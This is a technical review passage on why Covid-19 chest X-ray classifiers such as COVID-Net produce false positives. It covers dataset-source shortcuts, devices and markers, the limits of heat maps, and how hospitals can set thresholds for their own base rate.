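COVID-Net's AUC was 0.74 on images from an Agfa X-ray machine and 0.60 on images from a Philips machine, though the abstract swaps these figures. Most of the Agfa images were taken with a grid that improves contrast, while most of the Philips images were taken without one. The intervals around the two AUCs overlap widely, so the choice of machine may not have affected performance. Risman and colleagues still advise hospitals to test a classifier on images from their own machines before using it.

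They concluded that open-source networks can successfully help with triage, but the evidence for COVID-Net is thin. The lower end of the interval for its AUC was 0.52, just above the 0.5 expected by chance, and one radiologist found as many infected patients with a third as many false alarms.

### Missed cases and different patients

A program that never flags anything would produce no false positives on old radiographs. CoroNet came close to this, with a false-positive rate of 1.3% or less on all three collections. At a base rate of 5%, its rate on CheXpert allows a PPV of up to 80%, but its positive results at Emory were worse than chance.

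A test that includes only Covid-19 patients cannot measure false positives, so a program that flagged every image would get a perfect score. *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes a test of this kind in which a ResNet flagged 78 of 88 images.

Combining a sensitivity from one place with a false-positive rate from another is risky. COVID-Net's sensitivity at Emory was 61.4%. Dividing this by its false-positive rates on the pre-pandemic collections gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 with CheXpert, 2.6 with MIMIC-CXR and 132 with ChestX-ray14. At a base rate of 5%, the PPV would range from 6% to 87%, depending on the collection.

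Even a collection not used in training may differ from a clinic's patients. The average age was 60 in CheXpert and 46 in ChestX-ray14. How the images are taken also matters. Patients who are in isolation or too ill to stand often have an anteroposterior (AP) radiograph, in which the X-rays pass from front to back instead of the usual back to front. In the training data that Harkness and colleagues used in 2024, 83% of the infected patients' images were AP, compared with 65% of the others. Their best network gave false positives more often on AP images from Leeds. A collection with few AP images could therefore make a classifier's false-positive rate look lower than it would be on an isolation ward.

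A hospital can reduce these differences by using its own archive. The researchers in Lombardy took 115 of their uninfected patients from an equivalent period before the epidemic, which helps match the season and the usual winter infections. Goldstein and colleagues' pre-pandemic images came from the same machines as their Covid-19 images. ResNet-50 had a false-positive rate of 7.6% on these pre-pandemic images.

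Testing on radiographs from before Covid-19 becomes less useful with time. At the end of 2026, the newest radiographs that certainly predate the disease are seven years old. A hospital that has replaced its X-ray machines since 2019 can still use its archive to look for a large false-positive bias, but it needs radiographs from recent patients with negative RT-PCR tests to measure the false-positive rate on its current equipment.

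## Finding out what triggers the false positives

COVID-Net flagged more than half of the old radiographs from Stanford and almost none of those from the NIH. These rates show a false-positive bias, but a hospital also needs to know what in an image raises the score, so that it can predict which of its own patients the network will wrongly flag.

### Recognising the collection

Many early training sets, including COVIDx, combined Covid-19 images from one group of collections with non-Covid-19 images from another. Collections differ in contrast, sharpness, lettering and patient age, and these differences are often easier to detect than a faint haze in the lungs. A network can therefore score well on test images from the same collections by recognising where each image came from.

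In a clinic, all the images come from the same few machines. The network will flag infected and uninfected patients alike if those images resemble the collections that supplied the positives, and it will label nearly everyone negative if they resemble the collections that supplied the negatives.

Researchers who used public data often had no way to check for this. *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues, 2021) identified more than 100 public datasets, but only nine had enough documentation to assess the risk of bias. Most of the datasets used in 201 journal papers were not among the nine. The review excluded merged datasets because they contain the faults of every source and add the risk that a network will learn to recognise which source an image came from.

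### Swapping the sources

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested for this directly. They started with two datasets:

- BIMCV came from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain. Every image had an RT-PCR result from the same day, and the uninfected patients included some with other types of pneumonia.
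- COVIDxB8 was a later version of COVIDx. All its negatives came from the RSNA contest and its positives from five other collections.

Dhont and colleagues then made two more datasets by swapping the classes. One combined the Spanish positives with the RSNA negatives, and the other combined the COVIDx positives with the Spanish negatives. Each of the four test sets had 300 positive and 300 negative images. They trained VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 on each dataset, and tested COVID-Net with weights its developers had released in March 2021. Beforehand, they resized all images to the same size and evened out the brightness values to make the sources look more alike.

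The false-positive rate can be calculated from the reported PPV and sensitivity. For example, when VGG19 was trained and tested on the Spanish images, it flagged 296 patients, of whom 213 were infected. About 83 of the 300 uninfected patients (28%) were therefore false positives. The table gives all the results for VGG19.

| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | PPV | False-positive rate (derived) |
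|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDxB8 | COVIDxB8 | 85% | 98% | 2% |
| COVIDxB8 | Spanish | 44% | 56% | 35% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 71% | 72% | 28% |
| Spanish | COVIDxB8 | 72% | 58% | 52% |
| Spanish positives, RSNA negatives | Same sources | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Spanish positives, RSNA negatives | Sources swapped | 42% | 30% | 98% |
| COVIDx positives, Spanish negatives | Same sources | 94% | 100% | under 1% |
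| COVIDx positives, Spanish negatives | Sources swapped | 5% | 10% | 45% |

In the first swap, every Spanish image in the training data was positive. VGG19 flagged about 294 of the 300 uninfected Spanish patients, and the other three networks flagged between 95% and 100% of them. In the second swap, every Spanish image in the training data was negative, and VGG19 found only 15 of the 300 infected Spanish patients.

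A network that had learned nothing would have a PPV of about 50% on these balanced test sets. VGG19's PPV was only 10%, so it had learned something that led it to the wrong class once the positive and negative images swapped sources.

COVID-Net did no better than the others. Its PPV was 99% on COVIDxB8 and 55% on the Spanish images, where it flagged about 34% of uninfected patients. The 99% figure may be too high, because Dhont and colleagues had enlarged the test set with 226 images from the public training set, and COVID-Net had probably been trained on them.

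The Spanish dataset gives a more realistic picture of what these networks can do, because its positives and negatives came from the same hospitals. Specificity was about 72% for VGG19 and 77% for ResNet50. At a base rate of 5%, these figures give PPVs of 12% and 13%. A hospital that relied on VGG19's results on COVIDxB8 would expect a PPV of about 72%. (The paper's text gives a specificity range of 56% to 76%, but its table of results implies 65% to 81%. The abstract also gives the highest PPV as 0.72, whereas DenseNet201 reached 0.76.)

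Shortcuts are not the only reason for the lower scores. Dhont and colleagues point out that some of the infected Spanish patients probably had no visible disease and that RT-PCR had probably missed some infections.

They also describe the networks trained on Spanish images as fairly consistent on outside data. VGG19's sensitivity did barely change, but its false-positive rate rose from 28% to 52%, so even a network trained on data from a single source can produce many more false alarms elsewhere.

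### What gives the source away

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection a radiograph came from without seeing the lungs. They covered the centre of every image with a black square, then trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to tell four collections apart: CheXpert, the NIH images, a set of children's radiographs and the repository that supplied most early Covid-19 images. The largest black square hid 69% of the area of a square image, including most of the lungs.

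The network could still distinguish any two of the collections, with AUCs from 0.93 to 0.999. For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for a network that detected pneumonia with the lungs visible. A Covid-19 classifier could therefore get an excellent score on these collections using only the edges of the image.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the Covid-19 repository from two of the other collections and tested it on the third. It labelled nearly all the images in the third collection as Covid-19. They suggest that each of the other collections had a consistent look, but the Covid-19 repository did not, because doctors from all over the world had uploaded its images. The network could have learned to recognise the two other collections in its training data and to label everything else as Covid-19. This could also explain why COVID-Net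 flagged so many images from hospitals that were not in its training data.

Dhont and colleagues did the opposite and blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing, which removes lettering and any device outside the lungs. VGG19, trained on COVIDxB8, still had a PPV of 97% on that dataset and only 61% on the Spanish images. In a balanced test set, the likelihood ratio is PPV / (1 − PPV), so masking raised the ratio on the Spanish images from 1.3 to 1.6. The other three networks improved slightly, but none exceeded a ratio of 1.7. Most of the bias therefore remained, and Dhont and colleagues attribute it to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise.

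Masking helped the networks trained on Spanish images more. VGG19's false-positive rate on COVIDxB8 fell from 52% to 32%, which suggests that some of its false positives came from features outside the lungs.

Researchers still propose masking as a remedy. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, recommend it for reliable Covid-19 detection and report a PPV of 95.21%. However, they split a single pool of images into training and test sets, and a high PPV on such a test cannot show that masking has worked. The masked VGG19 of Dhont and colleagues did even better on a test of that kind but still failed on outside images.

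Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, measured two of the remaining cues, contrast and sharpness. They took 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, split them at random into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained a network, which they call a shortcut detective, to separate the halves. It could learn only the alteration, since none of the patients had disease to detect.

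Each detective had to pass two tests. On data whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same months, its AUC for separating the two classes had to be close to 0.5. When the researchers altered one class of those data, it had to separate the classes almost perfectly.

On COVIDx, the sharpness detective separated Covid-19 images from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81. Neither had been trained on any Covid-19 cases. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, including the Spanish one, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 there and 0.57 to 0.61 on those three datasets.

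The problem extends beyond the collections that volunteers put together in the spring of 2020. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) used 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of four large collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the Spanish collection PadChest. They gave all the images the same format and size, and kept each patient's images together. ResNet50 identified the collection an image came from about 99% of the time, even when it was shown only the lungs and heart, compared with 25% for guessing.

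When Dack and Dai then reduced each image to the outlines of the organs, ResNet50 still identified the source collection 89% of the time. When they instead shuffled all the pixels of the lung and heart images, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the range of brightness values, it was right 58% of the time. Random changes to intensity and texture during training hardly helped. A developer who takes positives from one of these collections and negatives from another would therefore still give the network an easy shortcut, even after preparing the images carefully.

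### Tubes, markers and machines

Other shortcuts are visible objects, such as the disk-shaped markers that Harkness and colleagues found on the Covid-19 images in one of the collections that make up COVIDx. Nearly all the children's images in COVIDx were in the class for other types of pneumonia, so chest size was another possible shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks learned to recognise the source of an image when positives and negatives came from different places. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper also found that the networks used the lead markers that show which way round the patient is.

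Breathing tubes, heart-monitor wires and pacemakers are harder to deal with because they are related to illness. Swaraj and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of Covid-19 images show such objects, while images of uninfected patients show none. On such data, a program that flagged every image with a wire would have a PPV of 100%. The same program would flag everyone in an intensive care unit where every patient is on a monitor, so its PPV there would equal the base rate.

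Shortcuts can exist within a single hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a 2018 study, networks could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable radiograph was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common in one department than the other, so recognising the machine helped predict the disease. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

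Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition, which is a well-studied shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The paper examines MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical text that uses a ResNet-50 to process the images. Its AUCs were much closer, at 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without, but its predicted probabilities were too confident, and the pattern of confidence across its layers was consistent with a drain shortcut. The evidence is tentative, partly because the drain labels were unreliable. The researchers inspected five images labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three.

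### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's score. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how strongly each feature map in the last convolutional layer affects the score, then adds the maps together, weighted by that effect. The resulting heat map is coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps in ResNet-50 are only 7 cells wide, so one cell can cover a rib, a wire and a patch of lung.

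Wang and colleagues applied a different method, GSInquire, to COVID-Net. From several example images of Covid-19 cases, they concluded that the network was not relying on improper cues such as markings on the film or imaging artefacts.

Later audits reached the opposite conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues used Grad-CAM on COVID-Net's false positives, and the maps mainly highlighted breathing tubes and other support devices. In Leeds, Harkness and colleagues had 500 maps from networks trained on COVIDx reviewed. These maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches typical of Covid-19. Dhont and colleagues used a third method on their other four networks and often found the most influential regions outside the lungs. Networks with similar scores also had very different maps.

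The disagreement over COVID-Net may have arisen because Wang and colleagues looked at images of infected patients, while Banerjee and colleagues looked at false positives. But even a map centred on the lungs would not have ruled out a shortcut. Dack and Dai made heat maps for their network that identified which collection an image came from, a task unrelated to diagnosis, and these maps also highlighted the lungs and heart. A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the network is responding to haze or to the contrast of the film.

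A map that highlights a breathing tube is better evidence, but it should still be checked against a count. Banerjee and colleagues report that COVID-Net flagged 52.7% of the CheXpert images with support devices and 55.3% of all CheXpert images, so devices did not make a false positive more likely. In MIMIC-CXR, it flagged 21.2% of images with devices and 23.4% of all images. Their text could also mean that 52.7% and 21.2% of the flagged images showed devices, in which case the comparison would also require the share among unflagged images. Devices may have triggered some of the false positives, but these counts do not support the idea that they were the main cause.

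### Why an outside test can miss a shortcut

A network that relies on how images in one collection look will usually do badly on images from elsewhere. However, some shortcuts work in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues and Dhont and colleagues both concluded that testing on outside images alone may not be enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease.

The direction of the X-rays can trigger false positives. In the British training data, 83% of infected patients' images and 65% of the others were AP (taken from front to back), so a program that ignored the lungs and flagged every AP image would have a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.65 = 1.3. It would do about as well at any other hospital that takes AP images of its sickest patients. VGG19, trained on COVIDxB8, had the same likelihood ratio on the Spanish images, so its small success there is no evidence that it had learned anything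 about Covid-19.

A more direct test is to change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this test to classifiers for fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained the classifiers on data in which the direction of the X-rays predicted the disease to varying degrees. They then used an image generator to produce a version of each radiograph as if taken from the other direction. A classifier that doesn't rely on direction should give both versions nearly the same score. The comparison exposed shortcuts that measuring accuracy had not revealed, and adding the generated images to the training data made the classifiers less dependent on direction.

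The generator may also change other things. Zhang and colleagues found that their contrast detective could separate real radiographs from synthetic ones almost perfectly, although the synthetic ones looked realistic. A change in score could therefore reflect altered contrast, so the test needs a control. The 2026 study included one. It also used a separate generator for the audit, so that a classifier could not pass just because it had already been exposed to the first generator's images.

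### False positives that remain with hospital data

The Leeds group first tested networks trained on public data, then tested others trained on hospital data. In 2021, Harkness and colleagues also tested their retrained versions of COVID-Net and CoroNet, and a third network, DarkCovidNet, on 1,369 radiographs from Leeds hospitals. Accuracy was 44% for COVID-Net, 22% for CoroNet and 45% for DarkCovidNet, compared with 86–88% on COVIDx. Labelling every image as Covid-19 would have given an accuracy of 45%.

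They also found that the networks had been trained on few real examples of pneumonia, the disease they most needed to distinguish from Covid-19. Of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images that COVIDx took from the RSNA contest, only 264 were labeled pneumonia in the original NIH data. The others showed fluid, masses, emphysema and other conditions.

In 2024, Harkness and colleagues trained ten networks on 20,515 radiographs from British hospitals, which reduced the problem of separate sources. In Leeds, where 16% of the images came from infected patients, the networks had PPVs from 23% to 34%. The best network, Xception Net, had a sensitivity of 65% and a false-positive rate of about 23%. At a base rate of 5%, its PPV would be 13%, almost the same as that of ResNet50 on Dhont's Spanish hospital data. Both figures are far below those from mixed collections.

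Other types of pneumonia caused some of the remaining false positives. Xception Net misclassified 40% of patients with these conditions, and when Harkness and colleagues left those patients out, its PPV rose from 34% to 98%. Most of that increase is due to a higher base rate, because the reported scores imply that nearly 90% of the remaining images came from infected patients. The false-positive rate also fell to roughly 10%, so other pneumonia accounts for a substantial share of the false positives.

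Other false positives may have been real cases of Covid-19. The researchers counted an image as positive if the patient had a positive RT-PCR test between 14 days before the image and 28 days after it. False positives were most common in images taken one to five days outside that window, when some patients probably still had visible Covid-19 pneumonia.

Xception Net also still used shortcuts. Its heat maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and lettering. Cropping the images to the lungs did not improve the results. With cropped images, the network misclassified 51% of patients with other pneumonia and gave more false positives on AP images. Harkness and colleagues suggest that cropping lowered performance because it removed lettering that the network had been using.

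Xception Net's results on images from Granada, Spain, are also consistent with a shortcut based on the direction of the X-rays. None of those images were AP, and a network that gave AP images higher scores would flag fewer people in such a set, both with and without Covid-19. Xception Net's sensitivity fell to 30%, and its false-positive rate, derived from the balanced test set, fell to about 5%. But the Granada hospital also defined a positive case more narrowly, so the cause is uncertain.

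### Checks to run

1. **Count the positives and negatives from each source.** If any hospital, machine or collection supplied only one class, the network could have learned to recognise it. This check needs no computing, only documentation.
2. **Predict the label without the lungs.** Black out the lungs in all images, then train a network to separate Covid-19 from the rest. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. A higher value shows how much of the classifier's performance could come from elsewhere in the image. A value of 0.5 does not rule out shortcuts in contrast or texture inside the lungs.
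3. **Predict the source.** Train a network to name the collection, using only uninfected patients so that the disease cannot help. If it succeeds, do not take positives and negatives from different collections.
4. **Swap the sources.** This requires two sources that each have both classes. Train on the positives from one and the negatives from the other, then test on the remaining classes. If the false-positive rate rises towards 100% or the sensitivity drops towards zero, the network is recognising the source.
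5. **Mask everything outside the lungs.** Retrain and test on outside images. If the false-positive rate falls, lettering or devices were probably responsible for part of it. If it stays high, test for contrast and sharpness.
6. **Compare false-positive rates among uninfected patients.** Calculate the rate separately for patients with and without breathing tubes, for AP and other images, for each machine and for each alternative diagnosis. Sicker patients have more tubes and more haze in their lungs, so compare patients with similar disease where possible.

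If these checks reveal a source shortcut, the best-supported remedy is to collect positives and negatives from the same hospitals over the same period. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on such data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.78 on images from the same hospitals and 0.75 to 0.79 on the three outside datasets, where the classifier trained on COVIDx had scored no higher than 0.61.

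## Setting the threshold for the intended base rate

A classifier trained on positives and negatives from the same hospitals can still raise too many false alarms if its threshold suits a different base rate. The hospital can correct this without retraining the network by changing the score above which a radiograph is called positive.

### Trading missed cases for false alarms

*Deep-COVID* (Minaee, Kafieh and colleagues, 2020) reported results at several thresholds, which was unusual at the time. It tested ResNet18 and three other networks, each with its last layer retrained, on 100 Covid-19 images and 3,000 other images. The table applies ResNet18's published rates to 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are infected.

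| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infected patients missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 72.4% | 0 | 2,622 | 16% |
| 0.17 | 98% | 90.7% | 10 | 884 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 92.4% | 25 | 722 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 95.8% | 45 | 399 | 53% |
| 0.35 | 85% | 98.3% | 75 | 162 | 72% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.17 avoids about 174 false alarms for each additional missed case, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 avoids only about eight.

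A clinic would probably see more errors at every threshold. The Covid-19 images came from one repository and all the others from CheXpert, so the network could have learned to recognise the source. A radiologist had also removed the Covid-19 images that showed no sign of the disease.

A threshold that suits one network may not suit another. SqueezeNet detected 98 of the 100 Covid-19 images at a threshold of 0.15, and ResNet50 detected the same number at 0.205. At that sensitivity, specificity ranged from 75.1% for DenseNet-121 to 92.9% for SqueezeNet. Minaee and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test images, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

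### Why the default of 0.5 flags too many people

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at 53 papers on medical images. About three quarters of the papers did not state how scores were turned into labels. Godau and colleagues took this to mean that the class with the highest score was chosen, which is the same as using a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes.

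The default threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors if the scores are correct probabilities for the patients being tested. Scores from a classifier trained on balanced data are too high for a clinic where infection is rare. A score of 0.5 from such a classifier means that the image is equally typical of infected and uninfected patients, so it doesn't change the estimate of the patient's chance of infection. In a clinic with a base rate of 5%, that chance is still 5%, and the default threshold therefore flags everyone whose chance of infection is above 5%.

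### Correcting the score

The odds implied by a score are the odds of infection in the training data multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the image, which is how much more common such an image is among infected patients than among uninfected ones. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio. Multiplying that by the odds of infection in the clinic gives the correct odds for its patients:

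corrected odds = score odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

For example, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Balanced training data have odds of 1, and a clinic with a base rate of 5% has odds of 1/19. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/19 = 0.474, which is a probability of 0.474 / 1.474 = 0.32.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. The table gives corrected probabilities for a classifier trained on balanced data.

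| Score | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 84% | 92% |

These probabilities apply to patients with exactly that score. With a base rate of 5%, the PPV at a threshold of 0.90 would be higher than 32%, because the flagged group also includes patients with higher scores.

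A hospital can move the threshold instead of correcting every score. At a base rate of 5%, it can flag the patients who are more likely than not to be infected by applying a threshold of 0.95 to the original scores.

With three classes, the same correction multiplies each score by the class's share of the clinic's patients divided by its share of the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a network trained on equal thirds gives a radiograph scores of 0.6 for Covid-19, 0.3 for other pneumonia and 0.1 for normal. If the clinic's shares are 5%, 25% and 70%, the corrected probabilities are 17%, 43% and 40%, so the highest-scoring class changes from Covid-19 to other pneumonia.

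The training odds must reflect the images that the network learned from, including altered copies. Minaee and colleagues had 84 Covid-19 training images, which they expanded to 420 with altered copies, and 2,000 images without Covid-19. With the 420 images, a score of 0.90 corrects to a 69% probability of Covid-19 at a base rate of 5%. Using the original 84 would incorrectly give 92%.

If the proportion of positive cases in the training data is unknown, the hospital can estimate the correction from its own patients. The correction adds the same number to the log odds of every score. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a pilot group with known outcomes and chooses the number that makes the average corrected score equal the share of the group with the condition.

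The correction shifts every score in the same direction, so the patients stay in the same order. It changes which patients are classified as positive, but it does not make the classifier better at separating infected patients from uninfected ones. It could not have made COVID-Net useful at Emory, where a positive result carried almost no information.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes the scores are calibrated. In a balanced dataset, this means 90% of the images with a score of 0.90 come from infected patients. Trained neural networks are often miscalibrated, typically because they are overconfident. If only 75% of those images came from infected patients, the true odds of infection would be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the corrected probability at a base rate of 5% would be 14% instead of 32%.

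Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides the log odds of every score by a single number, the temperature, which researchers fit on images with known labels. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75. But it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, so it cannot correct for a change in prevalence.

Good calibration at one site may not carry over to another. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, found an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of 1.4 percentage points on their development collection and 19 points on an outside collection. Malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the first collection and 38.4% of the second, which would explain part of the increase. But the AUC also fell from 0.94 to 0.79. A change in prevalence alone does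 not lower the AUC, so the images probably differed too.

The correction also assumes that infected patients' images look the same in the training data and at the clinic, and that uninfected patients' images do too. This is plausible if the only difference is the proportion of patients who have the disease. It fails if the clinic uses a different X-ray machine, or if its uninfected patients have heart failure while those in the training data were healthy.

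Correcting the threshold for prevalence can make a classifier perform much worse when the equipment changes, as Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) show in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells on breast cancer slides from two scanners and tested them on slides from a third. On one scanner, a ResNet-18 flagged 21% of cells as dividing, although 35% were. Standard methods that estimate prevalence from the network's own scores put it even lower, at 4% to 9%, because they assume that the scores within each class stay the same and so attribute lower scores to fewer dividing cells. Across the three scanners, correcting the threshold with such estimates reduced the F1 score from about 0.72 to between 0.52 and 0.55.

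The network still ranked the cells well, so a better threshold recovered much of the lost performance. Gao and colleagues shifted every score by the same amount, chosen to match a larger model's predictions on unlabelled images from the new scanner. This raised the F1 score to 0.762, which matched the score from a threshold chosen using the correct labels. The method requires a larger model that works well on images from the new scanner. A hospital without one should estimate its base rate from RT-PCR results rather than the classifier's scores, especially after changing machines.

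*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (2022) addressed cases where the base rate is unknown by training several classifiers, each suited to a different dominant class, and combining them according to the images being classified. This improved liver fibrosis staging and Covid-19 severity prediction when the mix of classes changed.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed case

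A corrected probability does not by itself determine whom to flag. That also depends on how much worse it is to miss an infected patient than to raise a false alarm. Suppose a patient's probability of infection is *p*. Flagging the patient leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, and not flagging leads to a missed case with probability *p*. Flagging has the lower expected cost if:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm < *p* × cost of a miss

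Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 50% if a missed case and a false positive are equally harmful, and 10% if a missed case is nine times as harmful. This threshold applies to the probability corrected for the intended base rate. For a classifier trained on balanced data and used at a base rate of 5%, a corrected probability of 10% corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.68.

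The costs need not be in money, but they must use the same baseline. In Elkan's bank lending example, measuring costs from different baselines leads to contradictory totals. In screening, isolating a patient takes up a bed whether or not the patient is infected. If isolation costs 1 unit and leaving an infected patient on an open ward costs 10, missing an infection costs 9 units more than isolating the patient, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

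By the same formula, if the training data are balanced and the base rate is 5%, the default threshold of 0.5 is right if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as harmful. A hospital might accept the first ratio during an outbreak, but it should choose the ratio deliberately rather than let the training data determine it.

Researchers can also build a cost ratio into a classifier by changing the mix of training images. Under Elkan's formula, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, keeping one in nine of the negative images makes 0.5 the right threshold. But Elkan found that rebalancing had little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the cost ratio afterwards. The finding may not hold for neural networks, which Elkan did not examine.

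A hospital with enough labelled images of its own can choose a threshold without calibrated scores by finding the one with the lowest weighted total of errors. For ResNet18 in the *Deep-COVID* table, if each missed case counts as nine false alarms, the lowest total is at a threshold of 0.25, where 399 false alarms and 45 missed cases give 399 + 9 × 45 = 804. At a base rate of 50%, the best of the five thresholds would be 0.17, and at 1% it would be 0.35.

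Tuberculosis programmes already choose thresholds locally for chest X-ray software. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to do this, developed in Tondo, a district of Manila. A project there had been using the program CAD4TB since November 2022 to help decide whom to refer for sputum tests.

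### A test on 30 imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues tested how much a change in prevalence worsens a classifier's performance and how much of the loss a correction can recover. They trained networks on 30 public medical imaging tasks, including one with Covid-19 radiographs. Each dataset had between 1,200 and 121,583 images in two to eight classes. For each task, they set aside 30% of the images to represent the setting where the classifier would be used, then removed some of them to make the classes increasingly unequal in size. The ratio of the most common class to the rarest ranged from 1 to 10. In a task with two classes, a ratio of 10 means a prevalence of 9% if the disease is the rarer class.

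Calibration became worse as the mix of classes moved away from the balanced development test set, and temperature scaling did not fix this. Only one method kept calibration errors close to zero across all the mixes. It added a separate correction for each class and weighted the calibration images by the expected prevalence. For example, if half of the calibration images show Covid-19 but only 5% of the clinic's patients have it, each Covid-19 image gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each other image gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

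In the 24 two-class tasks, choosing the class with the highest score worked well after this recalibration. Expected cost fell by 25% on average compared with the uncorrected scores. Godau and colleagues gave both kinds of error the same cost, so this means a quarter fewer errors. Thresholds they tuned on the development data did not work well at other prevalences. Slightly wrong prevalence estimates made little difference.

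They recommend five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence of each class in the place of use, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the other way round.
2. Recalibrate the scores, weighting the classes by that prevalence.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, using the same prevalence.
4. Assign each image to the class with the lowest expected cost.
5. Validate the result on data from the place of use.

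The first four steps take little work because they require no labelled images from the new site. However, the experiment favoured the method because the images for development and use came from the same datasets and differed only in the mix of classes. It also did not test a prevalence as low as 1%. Because it weighted both kinds of error equally, the recalibrated classifiers may have made fewer errors overall while missing more cases of rare diseases. A hospital that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would need to give misses more weight in steps 3 and 4.

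The group's journal paper, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds a way to estimate prevalence from data and reports that the estimates were accurate and reliable on the 30 tasks. This would make step 1 easier for hospitals without recent test results. But if the equipment has also changed, the failure that Gao and colleagues found is a reason to check the estimate against a count of real cases.

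### Comparing summary measures

Some common performance measures hide the effect of a low base rate. The table shows four of them for ResNet18 from *Deep-COVID* at a threshold of 0.17, where its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 90.7%. Expected cost is the average cost per patient, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9. The last row gives the expected cost without a classifier, from flagging either everyone or no one, whichever is lower.

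| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| F1 score | 95% | 52% | 18% |
| PPV at 98% sensitivity | 91% | 36% | 10% |
| Expected cost | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Expected cost without a classifier | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.090 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in all three columns. At a base rate of 1%, it is still 94%, even though nine out of ten positive results are wrong.

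The F1 score falls with the base rate, but it gives PPV and sensitivity equal weight regardless of how much harm each type of error causes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of its criteria. It also found accuracy and F1 improper for most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model can score better by giving wrong probabilities. It recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities in each outcome group, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives.

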